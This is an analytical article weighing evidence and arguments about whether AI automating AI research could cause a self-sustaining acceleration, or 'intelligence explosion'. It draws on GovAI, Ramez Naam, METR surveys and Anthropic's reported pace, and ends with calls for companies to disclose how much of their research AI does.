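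The share of work that AI does also can't exceed 100%. Going from writing a few per cent of code to writing more than 80% can bring a large one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at the work it already does, or keep taking over the tasks that limit how fast the rest can be done.

### Millions of copies

Chan and colleagues, in a GovAI paper, think this could happen. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Chan's co-authors include academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account. The group reports that some experts think full automation is possible within a few years. They call the evidence preliminary, but think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the bottlenecks from tasks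 that are hard to automate.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues give a similar range if labour contributes a third of research effort. A fourfold gain in employees' output leaves the loop about five times too weak, and a twofold gain about eleven times. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, so a shortfall of about tenfold, the pessimistic end of Naam's range, is plausible outside the leading companies.

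Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of OpenAI's research, that each further improvement takes far more compute and money, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. He grants that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The length of the pieces AI can automate has been growing quickly. The need for more compute and money is a more lasting obstacle, but like Thorstad's evidence of falling research productivity, it doesn't rule out an acceleration.

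That makes the value of extra AI researchers the main disagreement. Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares models of an intelligence explosion with experiments in which many AI agents work together. He finds that more agents solve many problems faster, but that adding agents soon stops improving their ability to solve harder ones. On his reading, millions of copies of today's models would add much less than the GovAI paper suggests. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a low λ, the parameter for duplicated effort.

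The experiments count against any forecast that treats a million copies of an AI as a million independent scientists. They are weaker evidence about a whole laboratory, which works on thousands of problems at once and can give each one to a different team of agents. Naam accepts that extra agents make work faster, and Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from many small improvements, while major new ideas come years apart. If so, many agents could still speed up research considerably, provided they had enough compute for their experiments.

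*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports a more optimistic argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research with mathematics. He argues that AI went very quickly from failing at simple sums to solving research problems, and that AI research has a similar supply of overlooked results for a persistent system to find. The same article summarises a reply from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. AI's progress in mathematics is good evidence that its abilities can improve suddenly. It is less useful for predicting the pace of AI research, because a proof can be checked with few resources, while testing a new training method may need a large experiment.

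Before most of this evidence appeared, forecasters thought slower progress was more likely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

### Signs of a faster pace at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* says that by early November the company had acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But in June, Anthropic used that term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and a doubled pace doesn't show that such a system exists.

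*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report that examined Anthropic's unpublished data. METR was confident that the company's acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development, but outsiders can't check it, and it relies on Anthropic's own capability index instead of the public ECI.

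Even if both claims are right, the loop could be well below the threshold. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times its old level, or by a factor of about 1.7. If the loop has already taken full effect, the formula gives a strength of 0.4. The strength could be higher if much of the effect is still to come. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising to three and then four times its old level, even if staff and compute stopped growing.

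Catching up may explain why Anthropic's results differ from the steady ECI trend. The trend follows the best public model from any company, and a company that starts behind can advance faster than the frontier while it catches up. Todd gives this as a reason for caution about revenue, which seemed to be accelerating across the industry because Anthropic was overtaking its rivals. Public scores also lag behind the models that companies use internally. If Anthropic's faster pace reflects more than catching up, the ECI should rise faster as Anthropic releases its internal models, provided it stays at the frontier.

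The price of compute is harder to interpret. Todd suggests watching it because better algorithms make each chip more valuable, so prices should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. Prices might already have been rising when he wrote, but they also rise when more customers want to use AI, so a rise alone can't show that research has accelerated.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve and how they divide their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much the same data, and also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a million AI researchers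 would speed up progress far less than one would expect from their number.
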